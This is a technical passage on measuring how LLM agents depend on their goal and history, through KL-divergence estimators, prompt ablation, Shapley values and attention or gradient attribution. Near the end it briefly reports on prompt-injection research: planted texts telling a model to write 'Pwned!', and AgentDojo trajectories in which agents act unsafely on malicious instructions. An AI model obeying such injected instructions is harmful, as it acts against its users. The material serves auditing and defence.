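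The chain rule also applies to whole episodes. Fujikawa and colleagues write the divergence between two agents' episodes as a sum over steps, averaged over the histories that the first agent produces. If the second agent is one that always receives the blind prompt, adding up the divergences along the first agent's recorded episodes estimates how different the two agents' episodes would be, without running the blind agent. The sum does not measure whether the blind agent would succeed.

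### The desklamp step with numbers

Suppose a better agent than the one in the desklamp episode is at shelf 1 at step 35. It has four possible actions and chooses one without writing any reasoning, so we can treat each action as one unit. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Full prompt | Goal removed | History removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to desk 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
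| go to desk 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| go to bed 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| examine cd 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence from the full prompt (nats) | 0 | 0.184 | 0.116 | 0.515 |

For the blind prompt the calculation is

$$0.70 \ln \frac{0.70}{0.25} + 0.20 \ln \frac{0.20}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.721 - 0.045 - 0.161 = 0.515$$

Removing the goal alone gives 0.184 nats and removing the history alone gives 0.116. These add up to 0.300, less than the 0.515 from removing both. The missing 0.215 is the interaction from the two-by-two design with its sign reversed, averaged over the actions with the full prompt's probabilities as weights. This equality is exact and follows from writing each divergence as an average log-ratio. The interaction is negative here because the agent still leans towards the desks with either the goal or the history alone.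 It would be wrong to report that the goal accounts for 36% of the total and the history for 23%, since these shares leave out what the two have in common.

### Direction

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence from 0.515 to 0.603 nats. Qi and colleagues put the full prompt first, so the average runs over what the agent tends to do. This direction is also easier to estimate, because the recorded responces come from the full prompt. Estimating the other direction requires generating new responses under the blind prompt.

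The choice of direction matters most when the history rules out an action. For example, the history might show that "look at cd 2" has just failed, and the agent has learned to avoid it. With the history, that action has probability 0.001, and three other actions share the rest equally. Without the history, all four have probability 0.25. With the full prompt first, the divergence is 0.28 nats, because the avoided action has almost no weight in the average. With the blind prompt first, it is 1.17 nats. Much of a history's value is in showing the agent what to avoid, and the usual direction, with the full prompt first, gives this effect little weight.

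Papers on reinforcement learning often use the terms "forward" and "reverse" KL, where forward KL puts the reference model's distribution first. A comparison of two prompts has no reference model, so it is clearer to state which prompt's distribution comes first.

### One token or the whole vocabulary

At each position, the experimenter can compare the two distributions over the entire vocabulary or look only at the token the agent wrote. If they use only that token, the natural estimate of the KL divergence is its log-ratio. In the example, this is 1.03 if the agent goes to desk 2, −0.22 if it goes to desk 1, and −1.61 for each of the other two actions. The average, weighted by the agent's action probabilities, equals the KL divergence of 0.515, but no single action gives a value near it, and three of the four values are negative, which a KL divergence cannot be.

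Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have the same problem, because they often penalise the model for drifting from a reference. They use three estimators, k1, k2 and k3, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) defines alongside the full sum over the vocabulary. For the four actions above, the estimators give the following values.

| Estimator | Formula | desk 2 | desk 1 | bed 1 or cd 2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
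|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln(P/Q) | 1.03 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.515 | 0.86 |
| k2 | ½ (ln(P/Q))² | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.30 | 0.506 | 0.33 |
| k3 | Q/P − 1 + ln(P/Q) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 2.39 | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| Full sum | over all actions | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0 |

k1 and k3 are correct on average, and k3 is never negative. k2 is slightly off. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that k2 matches the divergence only to second order near equality, so it works when the two distributions are close. Removing a goal and a history is not a small change, and there is no reason to expect closeness.

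Results from Fujikawa and colleagues suggest how inaccurate such an approximation can be. Their distance between agents is essentially a sum of squared log-ratios, like k2, after subtracting each agent's average. For 28 pairs of models, they compared this distance with a directly measured KL divergence between episodes. It ranked the pairs almost correctly (rank correlation 0.95), but its values were too high by a median factor of 7.5. Part of this overestimate may come from scoring all the models on a shared pool of episodes instead of scoring each on its own episodes.

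The choice between k1 and k3 is less obvious. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) states that k3 is often preferred because it has lower variance, as it does in the table. But its formula contains $Q/P$, which becomes very large if the agent writes a token that was very unlikely under the full prompt and likely under the blind one. Amini and colleagues had this problem when they compared GPT-2, a small language model, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts to compute the estimators. With one continuation per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The k3 formula, applied to whole continuations, gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. It should be unbiased, so they attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. The instability came from rare negative reviews, which were far more probable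 under the original model than under the trained one.

Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position did best, with a mean of 6.76 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Amini and colleagues prove that the variance of this estimator is never higher than that of k1. In their experiment the variance was roughly half as large, so the estimator needs about half as many samples for the same precision. Its standard deviation is zero in the table but not in the experiment, because a real response has many tokens and its prefixes are still random.

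Summing over the full vocabulary takes little extra computation, since the model already computes a probability for every token. It is the best choice for anyone with access to the model's weights. The raw probabilities should be used, before any filter sets unlikely tokens to zero, because the divergence is infinite if a token has zero probability under $Q$ but not under $P$.

Training depends on the estimate's gradient, which is how the estimate changes with the model's parameters. *KDRL* (2025), a paper on combining reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, points out that k3 gives an unbiased value but a biased gradient, and that the reverse is true of k2. An estimator that works well for training an agent can therefore be a poor choice for measuring it afterwards.

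### Sum or mean

The chain rule produces a sum over tokens, but many papers divide by the number of tokens. KDRL, for example, adds up the estimates for a group of responses and divides by their total token count, which gives long responses more weight than short ones.

The sum and the mean can rank agents differently. If removing the goal adds 1 nat of divergence at each of four tokens and none at the others, the sum is 4 nats regardless of the response's length, but the mean is 0.2 nats per token in a 20-token response and 0.02 in a 200-token response. The mean will therefore make an agent that learns to write shorter reasoning appear to depend more on its goal. The sum can be larger for longer responses because small differences accumulate over more tokens. It is safest to report the sum with the average number of tokens, so that readers can also calculate the mean per token.

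Qi and colleagues do not state which convention they use for the divergence, whether they sum over the vocabulary or use only the recorded tokens, or whether they count the reasoning as part of the scored action. Their paper links to no code that would settle these points. Their formula for entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, sums over the vocabulary and averages over all the tokens in $a_t$. They may have computed the divergence in the same way, but this is a guess. Their values can presumably be compared with each other, but not with those of someone who had to make these choices independently.

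### The leak through the reasoning text

The agents in STAPO write their reasoning before each action. Teacher forcing puts the recorded reasoning into the context under both prompts, and that reasoning often repeats information that the blind prompt is meant to omit.

At step 38 of the desklamp episode, the recorded reasoning contains the task goal verbatim, "look at cd under the desklamp". Anyone scoring the next action, "examine cd 1", under the blind prompt would be scoring it with the goal in view. The same problem appears in two other episodes that Qi and colleagues print. In one, the agent writes that the goal is to put a cool bowl in a cabinet. In the other, it mentions that it has taken 42 steps and has not found the two spray bottles. The replayed thoughts in *Plans Fade Fast* cause the same kind of leak, but here it happens within a single response.

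As a result, the divergence is concentrated in the early tokens. To use invented numbers again, when the reasoning first mentions the desklamp, the full prompt might give the word a probability of 0.6 and the blind prompt 0.01, which contributes a log-ratio of 4.1. At the action, the two prompts might give "desk" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, a log-ratio of only 0.06. The goal still influenced the action, but it did so through the reasoning, which teacher forcing holds fixed under both prompts. The near-zero value at the action therefore does not show that the agent ignored its goal.

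The chain rule makes this precise. If $z$ is the reasoning and $a$ the action, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{z,a} \,\|\, Q_{z,a}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_z \,\|\, Q_z) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{a \mid z} \,\|\, Q_{a \mid z}) \big]$$

Scoring the whole response estimates the left side, and scoring only the action, given the recorded reasoning, estimates the last term. Neither estimates the divergence between the agent's action distributions under the two prompts when it generates new reasoning for each.

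An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the agent's thought is always either "find the lamp" or "look around". The thought is "find the lamp" 90% of the time with the full prompt and 10% of the time with the blind prompt. With either prompt, the agent goes to a desk with probability 0.95 after "find the lamp" and 0.30 after "look around".

- The whole response has a divergence of 1.76 nats.
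- The action after recorded reasoning has a divergence of exactly zero.
- The action with fresh reasoning has a divergence of 0.59 nats, since the agent goes to a desk 88.5% of the time with the full prompt and 36.5% with the blind one.

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The whole-response divergence rises if the model phrases its reasoning differently when it has a history, even if every action stays the same. The figure for the action after recorded reasoning shows whether the prompt still matters once the agent has written down its thoughts. This is useful for deciding whether to shorten prompts, but not for finding out whether the agent follows its goal. The version with fresh reasoning is the most relevant to whether the agent follows its goal, but it requires many new responses.

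Skipping the reasoning also avoids the leak and takes less compute. The experimenter opens the action field directly after each prompt and scores every available action there. ALFWorld lists its admissible actions, 32 in the episode with the bowl and 16 in the one with the spray bottles, so the experimenter can compute the probability of each, rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and calculate the exact divergence between the two distributions over actions. But an agent trained to reason first may behave differently when it cannot. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-tidying experiment, agents responded far more to changes in the record if they reasoned before acting. Skipping the reasoning could therefore remove much of the dependence the experimenter wants to measure.

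Divergence can differ widely between parts of a response in real data too. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, compared a coding agent's full next-token distributions before and after a single training update, on the same recorded prefixes. The average divergence was 3.45 times as large for reasoning tokens as for tool calls. They changed the model, not the prompt, so the ratio does not carry over to prompt ablation. But averaging over all tokens would have hidden this difference, and it could easily hide a similar one in an ablation. It makes sense to report the divergence for reasoning and actions separately, since one forward pass under each prompt provides both.

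### When the scoring protocol changes the sign

*Agent Step Value* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a study of how to score an agent's individual steps, shows how much can depend on model-written text that an experimenter leaves in the context. Zhang and Li recorded an agent answering 100 biomedical questions using PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each question had four possible answers, including "none of the above", and each episode had 11 steps. For every step, they asked a language model to choose an answer before and after seeing the step's result, and recorded how the log-odds of the target answer changed. A positive value means that the step appeared to help.

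They did this with two protocols. In direct scoring, the model received only the state of the episode. In the other protocol, it also received a short text about that state, which a language model had written beforehand. The text added no new evidence, because the language model wrote it using only the question, the candidate answers and the same state. The average change was +0.163 with direct scoring and −0.160 with the added text, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. When Zhang and Li repeated the scoring, the two protocols gave different signs for 48.3% of the comparisons. Repeating the same protocol reversed the sign in only 0.3% of them, so random variation cannot explain the difference between protocols.

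Their follow-up experiment suggests a reason. Before the agent had retrieved anything, 97 of the 100 generated texts already contained a claim that at least one of the concrete answers had support. A scoring model that relied on such a claim would start out confident, so real evidence could add little. Zhang and Li then told the writer to use only explicit evidence and to mark anything else as missing. The unfounded claims disappeared, and the average change for the 65 retrievals that found something went from −1.915 to +3.894.

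Recorded reasoning in a blind prompt has much the same effect as these texts. It raises the baseline by supplying information that the prompt is supposed to lack, so restoring the goal and history appears to have less effect. The KL divergence cannot become negative, but it can shrink to almost zero, and the log-ratios of individual tokens can change sign.

The reversal of the averages is less robust than the disagreement about individual steps. When Zhang and Li weighted the four target answers equally, the direct average fell to +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The questions also came from a single workflow, so the 48.3% may not hold for other agents.

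### Averages and intervals

An evaluation produces one divergence per step of each episode. These values are not independent, because neighbouring steps share most of their history and attempts at the same task share a goal. Treating 2,000 steps from 100 tasks as 2,000 independent observations makes the result look more precise than it is.

Pooling the steps also gives more weight to long episodes, which are often failures. In STAPO's ALFWorld runs, an agent that never finishes takes 50 steps. If an agent solves one task in 10 steps with an average divergence of 1.0 nats and fails another after 50 steps with an average of 0.2, pooling the steps gives 0.33 nats, while averaging within each task and then across tasks gives 0.60. With these averages, an agent that fails less often after training would show a higher pooled divergence even if its behaviour in each kind of episode stayed the same.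 The average across tasks would also rise, because successes would replace failures, so it helps to report successes and failures separately as well. Light and colleagues use averages that give each task equal weight.

For the uncertainty, one can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Include every attempt and every step of each task drawn.
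3. Compute the average.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Zhang and Li do this with whole episodes, one per question, and keep all the measurements from an episode together. A comparison of two agents should draw the same tasks for both and compute the difference on each draw, because some tasks produce a high divergence in any agent. Qi and colleagues report average divergences without intervals.

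### The cost in forward passes

If the episodes already exist, the measurement takes two forward passes per step, one for each prompt. The two-by-two design takes four. These passes don't generate text, so they are much faster than running the agent. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and STAPO's maximum response of 512 tokens, each pass produces up to 77 million probabilities. One can compute the divergence at each position and store that instead of the probabilities.

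Qi and colleagues report a training overhead of 5.7%. One training update of their 7-billion-parameter search agent took 258 seconds with STAPO and 244 with GiGPO. The difference covers the extra passes for the trajectory-aware reward and for a penalty that keeps the model's behaviour under the blind prompt close to that of a reference model. The overhead is small because collecting new episodes and updating the model take up most of the time. A separate evaluation of recorded episodes includes neither of these steps, so the percentage does not apply to it.

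### When the provider returns few or no probabilities

Everything so far assumes access to the model's probabilities, but commercial providers decide what their APIs return. Before planning an experiment, it is worth checking whether the API gives log-probabilities, for how many alternative tokens, and whether it gives them for text the user supplies or only for text the model generates. Teacher forcing requires log-probabilities for supplied text.

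Even limited access to a model can be enough. Zhang and Li read the probabilities of answer labels from a hosted DeepSeek model. Each label was a short code for one of the four answers, so the model made its choice at a single position in its output. They repeated every measurement four times, moving the answers so that each appeared under each label once, in case the model preferred a particular label. The same method would work for an agent with a short list of actions. They also asked both DeepSeek and GPT-4o a separate yes-or-no question about each answer. Zhang and Li requested DeepSeek by a general name, and the saved results for two of their experiments show which model version replied. Anyone who spreads a measurement over several weeks should also save the version, because a provider may change the model behind a name.

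Action labels such as "option 2" have no fixed meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, give the example of a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. If the ablated prompt lists the actions in a different order, comparing labels is meaningless. In free text, several strings can express the same action, so their probabilities need to be added together before computing the divergence.

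If the interface returns only the most probable tokens, one can merge all the others into a single category. Merging never raises the divergence, so the result is a lower bound. In the desklamp example, keeping "go to desk 2" and merging the other three actions reduces the divergence from 0.515 to 0.446 nats. The categories must be the same for both prompts, so a token that appears in only one of the two lists has to go into the merged category.

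If no probabilities are available, the only remaining option is to sample the model many times under each prompt and count its actions. Pona and colleagues estimate an agent's behaviour this way, and use exact probabilities only if an action is a single token. Sampling also prevents the recorded reasoning from leaking, because the model writes fresh reasoning each time. The counts estimate the divergence between the actions themselves, which was 0.59 nats in the lamp example.

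The disadvantage is that this method needs many responses. After $n$ responses, the observed frequency of an action with true probability $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.7$, this is 0.10 with 20 responses and 0.05 with 100. The error of the divergence is larger because it combines the errors of all the frequencies under both prompts. For the desklamp numbers, a standard approximation gives a standard error of 0.14 nats with 100 responses per prompt. Reducing it to 0.05 nats would take about 750 responses per prompt for one step of one episode.

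Sampling also biases the estimate upward. Two sets of responses to the *same* prompt will have slightly different action frequencies, and because KL divergence is never negative, these differences don't average out to zero. If there are $K$ actions, none of them very rare, and $n$ responses in each set, the expected estimate is roughly $(K-1)/n$ nats when the true divergence is zero. With 100 responses per set, this is 0.03 nats for four actions and 0.31 for 32. If an action never appears under the blind prompt but does appear under the other, the estimate becomes infinite. Adding half a count to every action under both prompts prevents this but introduces another small bias.

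Computing the divergence between two sets of responses to the full prompt measures this noise directly. Zhang and Li's repeated scoring served the same purpose. If the divergence between the full and blind prompts is not clearly above this baseline, there are too few responses to detect an effect at that step. Averaging over many steps reduces the random error but leaves the bias, so one has to average the baseline over the same steps and subtract it. This correction is only approximate when the two prompts lead to very different actions.

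## Scoring which parts of the history drove a decision

The KL divergence gives one number per step for the combined effect of the goal and the whole history. A high value doesn't show whether the agent went to the desk because of its goal or because of something it read two steps earlier. Attribution scores divide the effect among the parts of the prompt.

In the invented desklamp example, the agent goes to desk 2 with probability 0.70 under the full prompt, 0.40 without the goal, 0.55 without the history and 0.25 without either. Leave-one-out gives the goal a score of ln(0.70/0.40) = 0.56 and the history ln(0.70/0.55) = 0.24. But removing both lowers the log-probability by 1.03, so the two scores leave out 0.23 of the drop. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they handle this remainder and how many times they have to run the model.

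### Feature ablation in STAPO

Qi and colleagues compute their scores by feature ablation, a form of leave-one-out in which the experimenter may replace a part with a substitute, called the baseline, instead of deleting it. A part's score is how much the log-probability of the recorded response falls when the baseline replaces it.

They used FeatureAblation from Captum, an open-source library for interpreting neural networks. For ALFWorld and WebShop, they randomly drew 128 samples from the test set and ran the agent eight times on each, for a total of 1,024 episodes, presumably per environment.

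Their description leaves out four choices that affect the result. One is the baseline, meaning what replaces the removed text. The function's name doesn't show which baseline was used, because the user can set the replacement. Deleting the text and replacing it with filler can give different results.

The scores also depend on how tokens are grouped into parts. If every token is its own part, the model can often guess the missing one from its neighbours, so removing "lamp" from "look at cd under the desklamp" may change little. The scores will then be lower than if the whole sentence were removed. Qi and colleagues probably used larger parts, because an ALFWorld episode has up to 50 steps and each prompt has up to 2,048 tokens, so scoring every token separately could take 100 million passes per agent.

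They also do not state whether they divide the change in log-probability by the length of the response or rescale it in some other way, nor how they combine the scores of many parts into one score for the trajectory. Suppose four lines of history have scores of +0.8, −0.5, +0.1 and 0. Their sum is 0.4, their mean is 0.1, and the sum of their absolute values is 1.4. Another agent with four scores of +0.1 has the same sum and mean, but its absolute values add up to 0.4. The two agents therefore use their histories equally if measured by the sum or mean, but the first uses its history 3.5 times as much if measured by the sum of absolute values.

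If the goal and history are treated as a single part and the experimenter deletes it, the attribution score is the k1 estimate of the KL divergence. It then adds nothing to the divergence, and the averages of the two measures should agree apart from sampling error. The averages that Qi and colleagues report are neither equal nor proportional, so they probably used different conventions for the two measures. Still, both measures could easily share an error, because they start from the same model and the same sort of ablation.

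### The same fact in two places

Agent prompts often contain the same information twice. In ALFWorld, for example, the opening observation puts a second copy of the goal in the history. Suppose the chosen action has probability 0.9 if at least one copy is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing one copy leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero. A reader would conclude from these scores that the agent ignored its goal, even though removing both copies would lower the action's probability to 0.1.

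The Shapley value avoids this. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applies it to the tools of an LLM agent, but the formula works for any set of parts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq T \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is a subset without part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the value of a prompt that contains only the parts in $S$. In this example the value is the probability of the action. The formula gives the rise in value from adding part $i$, averaged over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time to an empty prompt. The fractions are the weights in this average.

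Two copies can be added in two orders. The copy added first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8, and the copy added second changes nothing. Each copy comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is the average gain, (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. The two values sum to 0.8, and Shapley values always sum to the difference between having all the parts and having none.

Two parts may also matter only together. Suppose the agent at the countertop with a heated egg puts it down with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains both the goal and the line about heating the egg, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Removing either part lowers the probability by 0.8, so the two leave-one-out scores add up to 1.6, twice the real difference. The Shapley value averages a part's contribution over both orders of adding the parts. Each part contributes 0 when added first and 0.8 when added second,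 so each again gets 0.4.

| Score | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Each part alone, compared with neither | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Parts revealed in a fixed order | 0.8 and 0 | 0 and 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, though one agent would cope with the loss of a line and the other would not. The interaction from the two-by-two design, calculated here from probabilities instead of their logarithms, does distinguish them. Horovicz lists the same limitation for tools, where the method does not measure what two tools achieve only in combination. It therefore helps to report leave-one-out scores next to the Shapley values. The parts overlap if the leave-one-out scores add up to much less than the total effect, and they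 depend on each other if the scores add up to much more.

For the desklamp agent, the Shapley values on the logarithmic scale are 0.67 for the goal and 0.36 for the history. They add up to the total of 1.03, and each is about 0.11 above its leave-one-out score because the method splits the remainder equally between them.

An exact calculation needs a value for every subset of the $n$ parts, which means $2^n$ prompts. This takes little compute for a window as short as the desklamp agent's. The goal and two past steps make three parts and eight prompts. Treating each past observation and action separately makes five parts and 32 prompts. A history with 40 parts would take about a trillion prompts.

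### Sampling subsets

Horovicz reduces the number of runs by testing each tool's removal once and then a random sample of the other subsets. Each test runs the agent with a subset of its tools and compares the new answer with the original by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. With eight tools and a sampling ratio of one half, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256, but the number still doubles with every added tool. At the same ratio, 20 tools would take over 500,000 runs. For a long history, one has to fix the number of random orders instead. Fifty orders of 40 parts take about 2,000 prompts.

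The method doesn't need probabilities, so it works with any commercial model. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and a few tools from API-Bank, a collection of working programs for agents to call, the expected tool usually scored highest, including for six of seven questions after Horovicz had added four irrelevant tools. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This difference is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the score is itself calculated partly from the similarity after removing one tool.

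Text similarity would be a poor substitute for probability in ALFWorld, because an embedding model would score "go to desk 1" and "go to desk 2" as nearly identical even though they take the agent to different places. When log-probabilities are available, it is better to keep the Shapley formula and use the log-probability of the recorded action as the value.

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, spends a similar budget differently. As Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *AttnTrace*, it removes random sets of texts from the context, records how the probability of the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For a recorded agent action, the fit has the form

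$$f(m) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i m_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, and $f(m)$ is the score of the action under that prompt. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score. The fit penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This makes it possible to estimate many weights from relatively few prompts, provided that only a few parts matter.

If each part stays in the prompt half of the time and we ignore the penalty, the linear fit gives each of the two copies of the goal a weight of 0.4, the same as its Shapley value. With more copies, the weight falls below the Shapley value. If there are $k$ copies and any one of them is enough, each has a weight of $0.8/2^{k-1}$ and a Shapley value of $0.8/k$. For five copies, that is a weight of 0.05 and a Shapley value of 0.16. The weight is lower because random removal rarely deletes all the other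 copies, so the fit includes few prompts in which a given copy makes a difference. A goal that the agent restates at every step could therefore get almost no weight, especially after the penalty reduces it further.

### Revealing the history in order

An agent's history has a natural order, and Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, make use of it. They divide the record into components, each of which is one observation or one action, and reveal them to the model one at a time. After each component they compute the log-probability of the final action $a$. The temporal gain of component $C_i$ is the change it brings:

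$$g_i = \ln p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \ln p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

This takes one forward pass per component, and the gains add up to the total change between the first component and the full record. In one case, a financial assistant has instructions to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive laptop and later reports that it has paid for itself. The assistant then recommends a chair for $1,000. The user's report about the laptop has the largest temporal gain.

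The temporal gain is in effect a Shapley calculation with a single order. If a fact appears twice, the first copy gets all the credit, and if two parts matter only together, the later part gets it. Qian and colleagues argue that attribution should respect the order in which the agent received its information. This makes sense for finding where a fact came from, but less sense for deciding which old messages a program can delete, because a first copy with a high gain may be redundant once the fact appears again.

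The shorter prompts also create an artefact. If the model scores "go to desk 2" after a record that stops in another room, the action may not be available there. The component that first mentions desk 2 will then have a large gain because it makes the action possible, regardless of why the agent preferred it to the alternatives.

Within the components that score highest, Qian and colleagues look for the sentences responsible. Let $C$ be the record up to and including the selected component, and $s$ a sentence in that component. They define two quantities:

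$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \ln p(a \mid C) - \ln p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s) = \ln p(a \mid s) - \ln p(a \mid C)$$

The probability drop is the leave-one-out score, which is large if the sentence is necessary. The probability hold compares the sentence on its own with the whole record, and is high if the sentence is sufficient. The final score is their sum. The term $\ln p(a \mid C)$ then cancels:

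$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) + \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \ln p(a \mid s) - \ln p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

A sentence's score is the log-probability of the action given only that sentence, minus the action's log-probability given everything else. Computing the score takes two forward passes per sentence.

Adding an irrelevant sentence to the examples shows why this can work better than leave-one-out. With two copies of the goal, each copy scores ln 0.9 − ln 0.9 = 0, and the irrelevant sentence scores ln 0.1 − ln 0.9 = −2.2. Leave-one-out would give all three sentences zero. When both parts are needed, each part scores ln 0.1 − ln 0.1 = 0, and the irrelevant sentence again scores −2.2. The ranking is correct in both cases, but the values mean little, since sentences that matter score zero here. A one-sentence prompt is also very different from an agent's normal input.

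Because $C$ stops at the selected component, later repetitions of a sentence cannot hide its importance. But this also means the model may score the action without the observation the agent was responding to.

### Attention and gradients

All the methods so far change the prompt and rerun the model. Researchers with access to the model's internals can score every token in one or two passes.

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. In each layer, several "heads" update the representation of a token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights determine the proportions. Wang and colleagues first describe a simple score for a text $C_t$ in the context of a response $Y$:

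$$\mathrm{score}(C_t) = \frac{1}{|C_t|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C_t|} \mathrm{Attn}(C_t^i, Y)$$

where $C_t^i$ is the $i$-th token of the text, and $\mathrm{Attn}(C_t^i, Y)$ is the attention weight from the tokens of the response to that token, averaged over all layers, heads and response tokens. This takes a single forward pass over the prompt and the response.

AttnTrace addresses two problems with scoring a text by its average attention weight. First, only a few tokens in an important text receive much attention, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes their weights. AttnTrace therefore averages only the highest weights in each text. Second, redundant texts divide the attention between them. If two texts both tell the model to write "Pwned!", each looks less important than it would alone. AttnTrace therefore scores random subsets of the texts separately and averages the results, so that competing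 texts often appear without each other.

TracLLM, an earlier method, searches a long context for the influential texts and combines leave-one-out, single-text scores and Shapley values. On HotpotQA, AttnTrace reached a precision and recall of 0.95, against 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about ten seconds per case instead of more than a hundred. Much of this work concerns attacks, where the experimenters know which texts they planted. An agent's ordinary history has no planted text to check the scores against. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a line made an action less likely. In the desklamp episode, the line "Nothing happens" ought to discourage the agent from repeating its last action, but a high attention weight on it would not show whether it did.

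A gradient measures how much the probability of the action would change if a token's numerical representation changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) add up the absolute values of the gradient for each token, which again removes the sign. They note that gradients can highlight generic structure, such as formatting, that affects the output but has little to do with the question. The effect of a slight change can also differ from the effect of removing the token. If the prompt contains two intact copies of the goal, the probability may barely respond to a small change in either, so gradients can miss redundant information just as leave-one-out does. Qian and colleagues also ran out of memory when they computed gradients for their longer cases.

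| Method | Model calls for $n$ parts | Access | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, feature ablation | $n + 1$ | log-probabilities of supplied text | misses repeated information |
| Temporal gain | $n$ | log-probabilities of supplied text | result depends on the order |
| Drop and hold | $2n$ | log-probabilities of supplied text | scores single sentences out of context |
| Exact Shapley value | $2^n$ | log-probabilities, or outputs only | cannot tell overlapping parts from complementary ones |
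| Sampled Shapley value | as many as one can afford | log-probabilities, or outputs only | the same, plus sampling noise |
| ContextCite | fixed in advance, for example 64 | log-probabilities of supplied text | dilutes facts that occur many times |
| Attention | 1, or one per random subset in AttnTrace | model weights | has no sign; splits between similar texts |
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | model weights | has no sign; favours structural tokens |

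Methods that need log-probabilities or weights can compute the scores with a different model from the one that acted. Liu and colleagues use open models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to score the actions of GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public. These methods can therefore be applied to any recorded episode, but when the models differ, the scores measure how the scoring model depends on the history and are only indirect evidence about the model that acted.

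### Scores against annotated trajectories

To get a reference answer for comparing the methods, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences most likely to have led to an agent's action, and kept only those that all five marked. Drop and hold ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference is probably two cases out of sixteen. All the cases come from eight episodes that the researchers constructed themselves.

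In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) run a much larger test on 1,351 recorded trajectories. These come from AgentDojo, in which tool-using agents encounter malicious instructions in the data they read, and from two parts of Agent3Sigma, a set of security tests. The agent carries out its task in 409 trajectories, does something unsafe in 532, and refuses in 410. Each trajectory has one component labelled "primary", meaning the root cause of the agent's behaviour. A tool call and its result count as one component.

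A language model wrote the labels. A program then checked that they were formally consistent, for instance that the cause came before the effect, and another language model reviewed their content. Chen and colleagues also mention human review, but the validation procedure they describe is automatic. They acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations.

Chen and colleagues tested leave-one-out and temporal gain, which they call incremental attribution. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled component first. It also shows how often a rule that always picks the component immediately before the action would be right. Chen and colleagues do not report this rule as a baseline, but its accuracy follows from their counts of how far each cause lies from its effect.

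| Behaviour | Trajectories scored | Always the preceding component | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the task | 409 | 28.6% | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Acts unsafely | 531 | 35.6% | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refuses | 409 | 50.1% | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 37.9% | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Overall, temporal gain did slightly worse than a rule that needs no model. Leave-one-out did clearly better than the rule, but much of its success also came from cases where the cause was right next to its effect. For refusals, it was correct in 94.6% of those cases and 44.6% of the others.

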